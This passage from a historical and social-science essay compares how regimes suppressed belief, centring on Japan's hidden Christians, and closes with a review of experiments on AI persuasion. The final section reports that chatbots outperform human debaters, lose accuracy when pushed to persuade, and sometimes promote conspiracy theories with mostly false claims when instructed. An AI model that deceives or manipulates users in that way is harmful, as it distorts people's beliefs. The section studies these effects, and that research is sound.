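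Many who conformed were afraid for their souls, and Nogueira Ramos argues that their remorse was one of the main triggers of the revolt of 1637. Shortly before it began, a story spread in Shimabara that a torn Christian image had repaired itself overnight. A village head from the Amakusa islands said that people who had given up the faith returned to it when they heard the news. Later, the rebels in Hara Castle wrote to the shogun's army that they had changed their religion "while holding tears of blood" and couldn't bear to do so again.

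This resembles the sudden collapse of pretence in Kuran's model. A minor event persuaded some people to stop pretending, and thousands followed. The rebels then put the same pressure on others by threatening to kill Buddhists who refused to convert, and 73 people from one village fled to a neighbouring domain. Some of those who stayed probably pretended to be Christians. But Scott's theory fits better in one respect, because many of the rebels belonged to religious brotherhoods that had met for years and did not have to guess at one another's opinions. Some historians think that these groups made it easier to mobilise the peasants.

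### How the faith survived without priests

Officials executed the last missionary in Japan in 1644, according to *Beginning of the absence of missionaries and hiding of Christians*, a history of the Nagasaki region's World Heritage sites. Catholic teaching allows a lay person to baptise, but only a priest can hear confessions or say Mass. Hidden Christians could therefore keep baptising their children, but they had no ordinary way to obtain forgiveness for stepping on a holy image.

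This is why the booklet on contrition mattered so much, although it required a promise to confess that nobody could keep for more than two hundred years. In Kuran's framework, the booklet made pretending easier, which may help explain why the hidden communities stayed quiet after 1638. But the booklet had not prevented the revolt, which broke out 34 years after the Jesuits published it. The killing of almost everyone in Hara Castle probably did more to discourage another rising.

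The brotherhoods organised the communities. In 1621 Jesuits wrote rules for two brotherhoods in Shimabara, which required members to know the Lord's Prayer, the Hail Mary, the Creed and the Ten Commandments. Members met on one or two Sundays a month and gathered their households to pray in front of a Christian image. In one of the brotherhoods, everyone said a rosary when a member died. The Jesuits wrote in the rules that members could no longer go to church or meet priests, and so had to encourage one another.

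The missionaries had also recruited local leaders. In 1617, 81 Christian headmen in Shimabara signed statements in support of the Jesuits, and 51 of them described themselves as members, leaders or representatives of brotherhoods. Most of the Christians in southern Shimabara died in the revolt, but brotherhoods also existed around Nagasaki. A village head who belonged to one was also hiding his own faith when he vouched for his neighbours in the yearly register.

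The communities in Urakami, Sotome and the Gotō Islands followed a church calendar of 1634, adapted to the Japanese lunar year. MLIT's *The Transmission of Christian Lore* attributes it to Bastian, a Japanese evangelist. The calendar let their leaders tell them when to fast, celebrate holy days and hold baptisms without asking outsiders. Older members taught the young by reciting prayers and prophecies, and families copied out the few tracts they had.

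Some Christian objects could pass as Buddhist ones. Households in Urakami kept white porcelain figures of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of mercy, and prayed to them as Mary. During a wave of arrests in 1856, villagers are believed to have taken one of these statues to Tenpukuji, a Zen temple where monks knew about the Christians and quietly tolerated them.

Lords could also spread the hidden communities without meaning to. In 1797 the Ōmura and Gotō domains agreed to move surplus people from the mainland to the Gotō Islands, and hidden Christians from Sotome moved with them.

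### The Amakusa affair

In 1790 the village headman in Urakami reported 19 people to the Nagasaki magistrate's office as suspected Christians. According to MLIT, officials avoided identifying them as Christians to keep the case from growing, and acquitted them for lack of evidence. In 1805 officials arrested over 5,000 suspected Christians in the Amakusa islands, where part of the revolt of 1637 had begun. They treated the offence as a misdemeanour of heresy and eventually released the prisoners.

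If officials had found that these people were Christians, the law would have required them to execute about five times as many people as the shogunate had put to death for Christianity between 1617 and 1644, or they would have had to ignore the law openly. Four villages would have lost many of their farmers, and the government would have lost their taxes. The finding would also have incriminated the priests who had certified these villagers for well over a century, the village heads who had registered them, and the neighbours who had shared responsibility for them. In the surviving statements, no official gives this as a reason for avoiding the finding, but the rules of registration made it a strong one.

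Scott, in *Everyday Forms of Resistance*, described a similar situation in rural Malaysia. The law required villagers to give a tenth of their rice harvest as a religious tithe, but on average they delivered less than a fifth of what they owed. They held no protests, because evading the tithe was safer. The government could have prosecuted thousands of people but did not want to lose their votes. Scott adds that once evasion becomes customary, people come to expect it, and the rule becomes harder for any later government to enforce. The shogunate had no voters to worry about, but it too had a rule that whole villages had been breaking for generations.

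Another possible explanation is that changes in Christian behaviour had made believers harder to find. *Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan* attributes official tolerance partly to this, and also to the economic cost of enforcement and the declining threat from Christianity. Officials in 1805 may not have been sure whether the villagers were Christians, because the villagers had passed the tests of faith and hardly any official by then had met a missionary.

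In 1856, after informers reported the leaders of the hidden Christians in Urakami, the Nagasaki magistrate interrogated one of them, Kichizō, and wrote a detailed record of how the community practised its faith. His men also confiscated a metal figure of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. The authorities still treated the matter as foreign heresy rather than Christianity, a decision that uncertainty cannot explain. Several of the leaders nevertheless died in prison after harsh questioning.

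A magistrate who knew that people were Christians and recorded something else was therefore pretending, just as the villagers were. As long as both sides kept this up, the state could say that its ban was working, and most of the villagers could go on practising in secret.

### Ōura and the communities that stayed apart

French priests came to Nagasaki in the 1860s, after new treaties had opened the port to foreign residents, and their church at Ōura was ready in 1865. Soon afterwards, a group of villagers from Urakami visited it. A woman in the group told the priest, Bernard Petitjean, that their hearts were the same as his, and asked where the statue of Mary was.

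People in Sotome also had a tradition that priests would return. Bastian, who was martyred in 1659, was said to have foretold that after seven generations confessors would arrive in huge black ships and people could confess every week. MLIT remarks that his prophecies came true. Oral traditions can change to fit later events, so the wording may have been influenced by the events of 1865. But people who recited the promise to confess had reason to hope for a priest regardless of what Bastian had said.

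Nagasaki magistrates had known about the Christians in Urakami for decades but had been able to treat the matter as something other than Christianity. That arrangement ended once villagers told foreign priests that they were Christians, and in 1867 the magistrate raided their secret churches.

Other hidden Christians did not join the Catholic Church, even after the ban ended. On Ikitsuki, an island north-west of Nagasaki, most of the families kept their own rites. They continued to chant the prayers they had inherited and to practise Buddhist and Shinto observances. Joining the Church would have meant giving up those observances, which by then were part of how families honoured their dead.

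Their beliefs had also changed. One tract that the communities handed down, *Concerning the Creation of Heaven and Earth*, retells the Bible with major changes. Mary conceives when a butterfly flies into her mouth, and Pontius Pilate has become two men. Such errors are easy to make when people pass on stories for generations without a priest or a Bible to correct them. The French priests evidently thought the contrition booklet needed correcting too, since they printed a corrected version for their new parishioners in 1869.

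### Did conformity change belief?

The history of the Nagasaki sites puts the peak number of Catholics at more than 370,000, well above the usual estimate of 300,000. By the 1860s, there were at most tens of thousands of hidden Christians, although Japan's population had grown. Most of the converts' descendants had evidently stopped being Christian, and Kuran's 1993 article offers a possible explanation.

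Kuran distinguishes hard beliefs, which people base on their own observation and reasoning, from soft beliefs, which they hold only because others seem to hold them. He describes two ways an idea can disappear when people dare not express it. Within a generation, people judge what is true partly by what others say, so an idea that nobody voices begins to look wrong. Between generations, people tend not to think about questions that their ancestors treated as settled. A Christian farmer who conformed in 1630 knew what he was hiding. If he said nothing to his children, they saw only a family that honoured the Buddha, and his grandchildren might never have considered any other faith.

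The changes in practice partly support this argument. In Shimabara around 1630, most Christians would not openly worship the Buddha even under threat. By 1660, according to their monk, the villagers of Mie came to the temple every month to chant the name of the Buddha. On Ikitsuki, families kept up temple rites after they were no longer forced to. Practices that one generation followed under protest seem to have become normal for later ones. However, this evidence comes from different places, and the monk had good reason to praise his own parishioners.

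The loss of most of the 300,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. Some converts had only followed their lord into the Church and may never have believed strongly. Others died in the revolt. Above all, the ban removed priests, churches and books while imposing the rites, and a religion can fade because nobody teaches it, regardless of what people do at a temple once a month.

The hidden Christians are the main evidence against the argument. They went through the same registration and funerals as people elsewhere and were made to trample on images more often, yet some of their descendants still looked for a priest in 1865. Mie's villagers had chanted to the Buddha for two centuries before many of them returned to Catholicism. Nogueira Ramos suggests that conformity could even strengthen faith at first, because people who felt guilty prayed and fasted more to make up for it. Believers who stepped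 on an image under threat of torture also knew that the threat was the reason, so they had no need to conclude that the faith was false.

Both sets of evidence make sense if belief depended on the people around the believer. Most religious belief is soft in Kuran's sense, including a hidden Christian's faith and a neighbour's Buddhism. In a village where almost everyone was secretly Christian, children learned from parents, neighbours and brotherhood leaders that the faith was true, and people visited the temple to satisfy officials. Scattered families lacked this support. The woman in Hasami had one friend to whom she could show a statue, and if both women died without teaching anyone, their faith died with them. Scott's hidden transcript would then survive only where a group was large enough to maintain it, and Kuran's account would describe what happened elsewhere.

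The geography fits this explanation, but villages near Nagasaki also had the longest contact with missionaries, which may have given them deeper convictions as well as stronger organisations, so we can't separate the two causes. Neither theory explains much about people who simply accepted their situation. In a comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, a reader recalls Timothy Mitchell's objection that Scott saw too much resistance in peasants' everyday acts and too little resignation. Many villagers in 1750 may have gone to the temple without resisting it or believing in it.

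Nogueira Ramos points out that the hidden Christians were not the only people in Japan who practised a religion in secret. The domains of Satsuma and Hitoyoshi, in southern Kyushu, banned Shin Buddhism, one of the country's largest Buddhist schools, from the sixteenth century until after the shogunate fell. Its followers there also hid their faith and their religious objects. But Shin Buddhism was legal in most of Japan, so a believer who managed to cross the border could consult a priest at a temple in another domain. Christians in Urakami had nobody to consult between the 1640s and 1865.

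## How long the control lasted and what ended it

The Tokugawa ban on Christianity stood for 259 years, yet some villagers near Nagasaki were still Christians when it ended. Whether that counts as lasting control depends on the measure, and four are useful here. The first two are how many years the rule stood in law and how far people outwardly conformed to it. The third is whether an idea disappeared from circulation, so that people could no longer read it or hear it from anyone. The fourth is change of belief, meaning what people thought once the pressure had ended and they had less reason to pretend.

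| | Qin book burning | Qing book ban | Tokugawa ban on Christianity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the rule stood | 22 (213–191 BCE), 15 of them after the dynasty fell | About 70 years of visible effect (1770s–1830s); date of any formal end unknown, but no later than the dynasty's fall in 1912 | 259 (1614–1873), the last five after the shogunate fell |
| Conformity | Unknown; some owners hid books | Publishers avoided banned fields and many harmless ones; how many people kept banned books at home is unknown | Nearly everyone registered with a temple from the 1660s; how many were pretending is unknown |
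| Disappearance from circulation | Most chronicles of the rival states lost; the *Songs* survived whole and the *Documents* in part | 1,319 of 3,102 banned titles lost; publishing in the banned fields recovered after 1840 | No priests after 1644 and few books; prayers survived by memory in parts of Kyushu |
| Change of belief after the pressure ended | Unknown | Mostly unknown; weak survey evidence of lower trust, but not of greater support for the orthodoxy | Perhaps 30,000 kept the faith, from about 300,000 in 1614; how sincerely the other converts' descendants were Buddhist is unknown |

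The last row has the most gaps because nobody in these states could ask people what they believed and expect a safe, honest answer.

### How the bans ended

The Qin ban outlived the dynasty by fifteen years, until Emperor Hui of the Han repealed a rule that people were already ignoring.

In Qing China, the ban weakened as the officials who enforced it lost power. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and forced it to open five ports to foreign trade. From 1850 the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed tens of millions of people, took much of the lower Yangtze region out of the court's control for years. Publishing revived early in the treaty ports and in other prefectures along the coast and the Yangtze, and Bai and colleagues think that both foreign pressure and war contributed. Their effects would be hard to separate because they weakened the state in many of the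 same places.

The recovery did not make up for the lost decades. Books on the natural sciences, about 11 per cent of all titles, had declined and revived much as other books had, so caution had spread well beyond politics. The reformer Liang Qichao later blamed censorship for the period's intellectual stagnation, which coincided with the Industrial Revolution in Europe.

Foreign governments played a more direct part in ending the Japanese ban. When Commodore Matthew Perry negotiated the first treaty between Japan and the United States in 1854, he included a Bible among his gifts, and Japanese officials made him take it back. *From Prohibition to Toleration* (Abe 1978) notes that the officials treated the ban as a matter of law and showed no interest in what Christianity taught. Three years later the Dutch negotiator Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius warned the shogunate that making people step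 on Christian symbols might give Western powers an excuse for war. The shogunate ordered an end to the practice on 29 December 1857 but told him that Christian books and pictures were still illegal. Treaties signed in 1858 let foreigners worship in Japan but did nothing for Japanese Christians.

After the meeting at Ōura in 1865, French priests went to Urakami at night or in disguise and told the villagers that a Christian could not pretend to be a Buddhist. In 1866 the villagers refused to help pay for a new roof on their parish temple. The village head avoided a criminal case by recording that they were willing to pay but too poor. He could not do this in 1867, when a family said openly that they were Christians and turned away the Buddhist priest who had come to conduct a funeral.

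That summer the Nagasaki authorities raided Urakami and arrested 60 to 70 people. Further arrests followed, and under interrogation 21 of the prisoners renounced the faith. The French minister, Léon Roches, appealed to the shogun, who released the prisoners on condition that they stayed in their village and the missionaries left them alone. In September the shogun wrote to Napoleon III that Japan would follow the West on religious freedom once its people had reached the same level of civilisation.

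The shogunate fell a few months later, and the persecution worsened. The new government ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor and based his authority on his descent from the Sun Goddess. In April 1868 it put up notice boards that again forbade Christianity and promised rewards to informers. Kido Takayoshi, one of the new leaders, wanted to behead the leading Christians of Urakami and exile the others. Fukuba Bisei, a Shinto scholar, objected that every subject's life mattered and that the government might still win these people back to the cult of the emperor. The emperor supported Fukuba, and in June the government ordered the exile of all 4,010 Christians in the village.

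It sent 114 leaders away that year. Western protests and a rebellion in the north delayed the exile of the rest until January 1870. MLIT counts 3,394 people exiled to 22 places, of whom 613 died and 2,911 came home in 1873, but elsewhere it puts the number who returned at about 1,930. The lower figure may leave out people who had come home earlier, perhaps after renouncing the faith.

Western diplomats met Japanese ministers in January 1870 to demand an end to the exile. Iwakura Tomomi, one of the most powerful men in the government, and a colleague replied that Christianity taught people to despise the emperor's divine origin, and that the exile was a domestic matter. The diplomats backed down, partly because they feared that pressing the government could set off an anti-foreign revolt. In 1871 Iwakura led a mission to America and Europe, hoping to revise the unequal treaties the shogunate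 had signed, and his hosts criticised the treatment of the Christians wherever he went. On 24 February 1873 the government ordered the removal of the boards, and less than three weeks later it ordered the exiles home.

Even after the boards came down, the constitution of 1889 allowed freedom of belief only within limits that the state could define.

Historians disagree about how much foreign pressure mattered. The usual view, which Abe has shared, is that the government gave way mainly to Western powers. Burkman (1974), in *The Urakami Incidents and the Struggle for Religious Toleration*, argues that domestic politics determined the direction of policy and that diplomats only sped up the change. Buddhists resented the official favour shown to Shinto, and the new leaders needed religious uniformity less once their power was secure.

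The timing partly supports Burkman, but domestic politics seems to explain when the government gave way better than why. Western governments had made much the same demand since 1867, and the Japanese gave way only after they had defeated their enemies at home. But the same government had renewed the ban in 1868 and deported most of a village to enforce it. Without the treaties, it had little reason to reverse itself five years later.

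The bans in Qin China and Tokugawa Japan both outlasted the governments that made them, because the next rulers inherited them and at first found them convenient or harmless to keep. A regime's lifespan is therefore a poor guide to how long its controls will last.

### From 300,000 to 30,000

MLIT estimates that around 30,000 people, mostly in western Kyushu, kept the Christian faith in secret while the ban was in force. Nobody ever counted them all, but local counts make a total in the tens of thousands believable. Officials arrested over 5,000 suspects in four villages at Amakusa in 1805 and listed 4,010 Christians at Urakami in 1868, which comes to more than 9,000 people in just five villages.

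The ban covered about ten generations of 26 years each. Suppose that in every generation the same share, r, of the Christians' children kept the faith, and leave population growth aside. Then

300,000 × r¹⁰ = 30,000,

so r¹⁰ = 0.1 and r is about 0.79.

On this simple model, Christian families passed the faith to 79 per cent of their children. Keeping only half would have left about 300 Christians in 1873, and keeping 90 per cent would have left more than 100,000. Starting from the higher estimate of 370,000 Catholics lowers the result only to 78 per cent. If Japan's population doubled during the period, as the usual estimates suggest, and Christian families grew like the rest, they must have kept about 74 per cent.

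A constant rate is a simplification, because the losses were probably much heavier at the start. In the first fifty years, converts who had only followed their lord could leave easily, executions and the Shimabara revolt killed tens of thousands, and the last priests died. If, for illustration, 40,000 Christians were left after two generations, families would have kept only about 37 per cent of their children in the faith in each of those generations, and about 96 per cent in each of the other eight.

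Both versions end with 30,000 Christians in 1873, but they give different results if the ban had lasted another ten generations. If families had gone on losing one child in five, about 3,000 Christians would have been left. If they had lost only about one in twenty-five, there would have been about 21,000. The second version is closer to what happened in the villages. Most of Japan lost nearly all its Christians early and some villages near Nagasaki lost very few, so few places can have kept 79 per cent in every generation.

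After the ban ended, some of the hidden Christians became Catholics, and others, as on Ikitsuki, kept their own rites. According to the museum site kirishitan.jp, still others decided after long debate to leave Christianity altogether and become Buddhist or Shinto, though they had practised it secretly under threat of death.

Those who kept their own rites faced a different danger, which was that people were moving away. Burkman cites an estimate that about 33,000 of them remained in Kyushu in the 1960s, and a sociologist's prediction that the group would die out within about ten years for this reason. The prediction was too pessimistic, but its reasoning fits the earlier evidence that the faith depended on living among others who shared it.

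### Mill's claim and the evidence of survivors

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that persecution often works, and called the saying that truth always triumphs over it one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He wrote that reformers had broken with the Catholic Church at least twenty times before Luther, and the Church had put them down. He thought persecution failed only where the heretics were too strong a group to persecute effectively. In his account, Christianity survived in the Roman empire because the persecutions were short and occasional, and Christians could preach almost undisturbed in the long intervals between them.

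Mill thought truth's one real advantage was that people might rediscover a true opinion after others had stamped it out, and that eventually someone would do so at a time when it could escape persecution and grow.

Bai and colleagues conclude more hopefully from the Qing ban that suppressed ideas can resurface after decades, once the state weakens. This does not refute Mill, because more than half of the banned books survived and heavy caution lasted only about seventy years, so some readers in the 1840s had grandparents who remembered the books. In Japan the pressure was continuous and nationwide by the 1660s, and about nine in ten lines of Christian belief ended. Christians survived in numbers mainly where they formed most of a village, which made them locally the strong party Mill had in mind, though they were a tiny minority in the country.

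Whether a lost idea can be rediscovered also depends on the kind of idea. Someone who had never seen the bamboo texts on abdication could still conclude that the ablest person should rule. But nobody could work out by reasoning what a conquered state's archives had recorded, and a fishing village that had forgotten the Lord's Prayer could not have reinvented it. Mill's consolation applies to truths that people can reach by thinking or observing, and is much weaker for historical records and for a religion that rests on a particular story.

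Persecution looks less effective than it was when it is judged by the survivors, because historians cannot count ideas that a state erased along with the record of erasing them. Historians know about the Christians of Urakami because some of them walked into a church in 1865. If the last believer in another village died in 1750 without telling anyone, historians would not know that the ban had succeeded there.

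One remedy is to start from a list made before the outcome was clear. Qing officials recorded the titles they banned, so researchers know that 43 per cent of them have disappeared. No such list exists for the Qin. Sima Qian reported that the chronicles of the rival states had burned, but he could not name works he had never heard of, and tombs preserve only what people happened to bury.

Records of persecution also overrepresent those who resisted. Nogueira Ramos points out that European writers learned about the Japanese Church from missionary reports meant to edify readers, which dwelt on the martyrs and gave very few pages to people who had renounced the faith. Until the 1980s, Japanese historians of the persecution, many of them Christians, also concentrated on martyrs. Yet martyrs were a tiny minority, and Nogueira Ramos thinks that in the early years more people may have renounced the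 faith falsely than sincerely. A reader of the missionary reports would overestimate open defiance and learn little about how most Christians behaved.

### What people believe after the pressure ends

Modern surveys allow researchers to study the fourth measure in other countries. The Spanish Inquisition, which lasted from 1478 to 1834, is a close European parallel to the Japanese system. It depended on secret denunciations by neighbours and relatives, and more than a quarter of its trials concerned things people had said or written. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials and estimated a total of about 136,000. That is some sixteen trials per municipality over three and a half centuries, so few people faced one. A sixteenth-century guide for inquisitors explained that the main purpose of trials and executions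 was to promote the public good and "put fear into others".

For each municipality, the researchers calculated the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They compared this with surveys and census data from 2000 to 2015, and with incomes estimated from the brightness of lights at night. Places with trials in a larger share of years are now poorer, and people there trust others slightly less and go to church more often. In a place with a trial in half of all years, the share of people with higher education would be about 2.7 percentage points lower than in a place with none. The average share is 47.5 per cent.

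The researchers tested whether the Inquisition had chosen places that were already poor or devout by looking for signs of wealth and piety from its early years. Heavily persecuted areas had produced fewer prominent religious figures before 1480, and the Inquisition was five times as active in places with an early hospital, which suggests that it went where there was money. When the researchers allowed for the hospitals, the link with income shrank by a third and the link with church attendance by about half. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly prove cause and effect.

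Church attendance is the most direct evidence about belief, but it is among the weaker results. The Catholic Church kept teaching in Spanish parishes after 1834, so regular attendance may be due more to that teaching than to old fear. Xue and Koyama, who studied Qing China, also found less trust where people had once informed on one another, but only the Spanish study found more devotion to the old orthodoxy.

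Schools can change private belief more deeply than inspectors can. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used two national surveys, from 1996 and 2006, of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted as committed anti-Semites people who answered 6 or 7, on a scale of 1 to 7, to three questions: whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

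About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, but about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. The youngest of them were six when the Nazi regime fell in 1945. The regime lasted twelve years, but its effect was still measurable more than fifty years later, in a country that taught the opposite. Men born in the 1920s did not show the same excess of committed anti-Semites. The researchers suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for Waffen-SS units with very high casualties.

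The effect of Nazi schooling varied with what families and neighbours already thought. In the third of districts that had voted most heavily for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, nearly 8 per cent of respondents were committed anti-Semites, compared with just over 2 per cent in the lowest third. The schooling also increased anti-Semitism more where these parties had been stronger. The numbers of local radios, cinema seats and party members did not predict the size of this increase. A former Hitler Youth member recalled that children like him had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to contradict what they were taught.

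All German children of those years went through both Nazi schools and a lost war, so the study cannot compare them with similar children who had only the war. Older Germans may also be more willing to admit to anti-Semitism in a survey, but in that case people born in the 1910s should have stood out even more than those born in the 1930s, and they did not. The finding lends some support to Han Fei's hope that people exposed only to approved teaching would come to share it. But even among those born in the 1930s, about nine in ten were not committed anti-Semites by this strict definition.

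The Chinese government today blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get round the block with cheap software. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested the effect of giving some people access to the blocked sites. A draft describes 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom received free tools to bypass the censorship for 18 months. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts the number of students at roughly 1,400.

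Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and fewer than 5 per cent used them to read foreign news. For the first four months, another group also received newsletters about foreign sites and quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

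These students came to know more about censored events, and their trust in the Chinese government was 21 per cent lower than that of students without access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had previously underestimated the value of foreign news, not that they had been too frightened to look at it. The information spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. They calculate that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access, but not if all of them also received the encouragement.

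The participants were students at universities in the capital, and they reported their political views to researchers who worked under the government the students were judging. The browsing records and the payments are stronger evidence, because they did not depend on students stating their views. The experiment suggests that an idea can drop out of most people's lives while remaining easy to reach online. It also suggests that opinions people hold because they haven't heard the other side can change within months. Beliefs that people learned at school and shared with their families lasted for decades after the schools changed their lessons.

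Rewards kept an orthodoxy in place for longer than any of these bans did. From 1315, candidates in China's civil service examinations had to interpret the classics as the philosopher Zhu Xi had. With some interruptions, this remained the standard for nearly six centuries, more than twice as long as the Japanese ban lasted. Families paid for the schooling because an official post brought income and honour, and the state needed no inspectors because candidates who departed from the approved reading failed. But examiners could judge only what candidates wrote, and many candidates had prepared with Lü Liuliang's anti-Manchu editions. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, after military defeats had convinced officials that the country needed modern schools.

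## What AI systems can do to people's beliefs

The Yongzheng emperor tried to persuade his subjects that Manchu rule was legitimate by sending the same book to every school. Unlike the book, a chatbot can reply to a student who has doubts. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of text.

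AI systems could affect what people believe by arguing with them, by withholding or distorting the information they look for, or by drawing many users towards the same opinions without anyone intending it. Researchers have measured the effects of AI arguments in large experiments. There is good evidence that states influence what models answer, but less evidence about how those answers affect readers, and less still that using the same systems makes people's opinions converge.

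### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy question. They then exchanged typed messages with a partner for about fourteen minutes and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

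Fifty-six debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. The AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. In the main analysis, no individual human persuader matched the AI's average.

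The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them.

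An earlier and larger set of experiments also found that information persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Supplying facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. Giving the model personal details so it could tailor its arguments added less than a point. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one when the researchers added a program that chose the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies.

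These gains came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers had validated against professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

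The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model told to make many claims may simply make more mistakes. But in the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

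Opinions about well-known politicians move less. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Most of the shift came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. Opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer voters had a settled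 view. The researchers told every chatbot to stick to facts, but those that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades. About a third of the effect on voters remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 British study. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

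The AI's effect did not fade at a constant rate. If it had shrunk to 40 per cent of its size every month, about a ten-thousandth would have remained after ten months, but about 14 per cent did. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a change in opinion fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up. This matters for comparing AI with the states in earlier sections, because schools and temples reached the same people repeatedly for years.

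### Debunking and promoting conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories described a theory and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against them. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, the effect persisted through most of the changes made to the conversations.

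Those theories were mostly old, and the text that models learn from contains plenty of evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) repeated the test within days of two events that the public still knew little about: the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with a control conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts.

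The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the second experiment, the main planned analysis showed no effect on what people believed about a later mass shooting.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, had about the same effects. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model told the truth, but participants thought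 the misleading chatbot had the stronger arguments, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Mill denied that truth always triumphs over persecution, and these results suggest that it has no automatic advantage in conversation either.

Whoever runs an AI system can make it less effective at spreading false beliefs. An instruction to use only accurate information cut GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them. Three other leading models usually complied, and between 41 and 89 per cent of the claims they made for the theories were false. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods lowered people's belief in the theories to below its starting level.

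### Belief and behaviour

In these experiments, people's behaviour did not always change with their beliefs. In the last of the four, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by at most 9 points, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from no change. Many people had privately moved towards the theory without being ready to support it in public, whereas the hidden Christians had changed their conduct and kept their belief.

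Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. Supplying information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but produced the fewest signatures. The conversations mainly got people who already sympathised with the cause to act.

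These effects on behaviour may also be brief. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had heard no appeal.

### Limits of the persuasion experiments

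Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, who knew they were in a study. Nature Asia notes that participants in the voter experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can close the chat or hear the other side an hour later. Most of the Beijing students who received free access to uncensored news made little use of it, and many people may be similarly uninterested in spending fourteen minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

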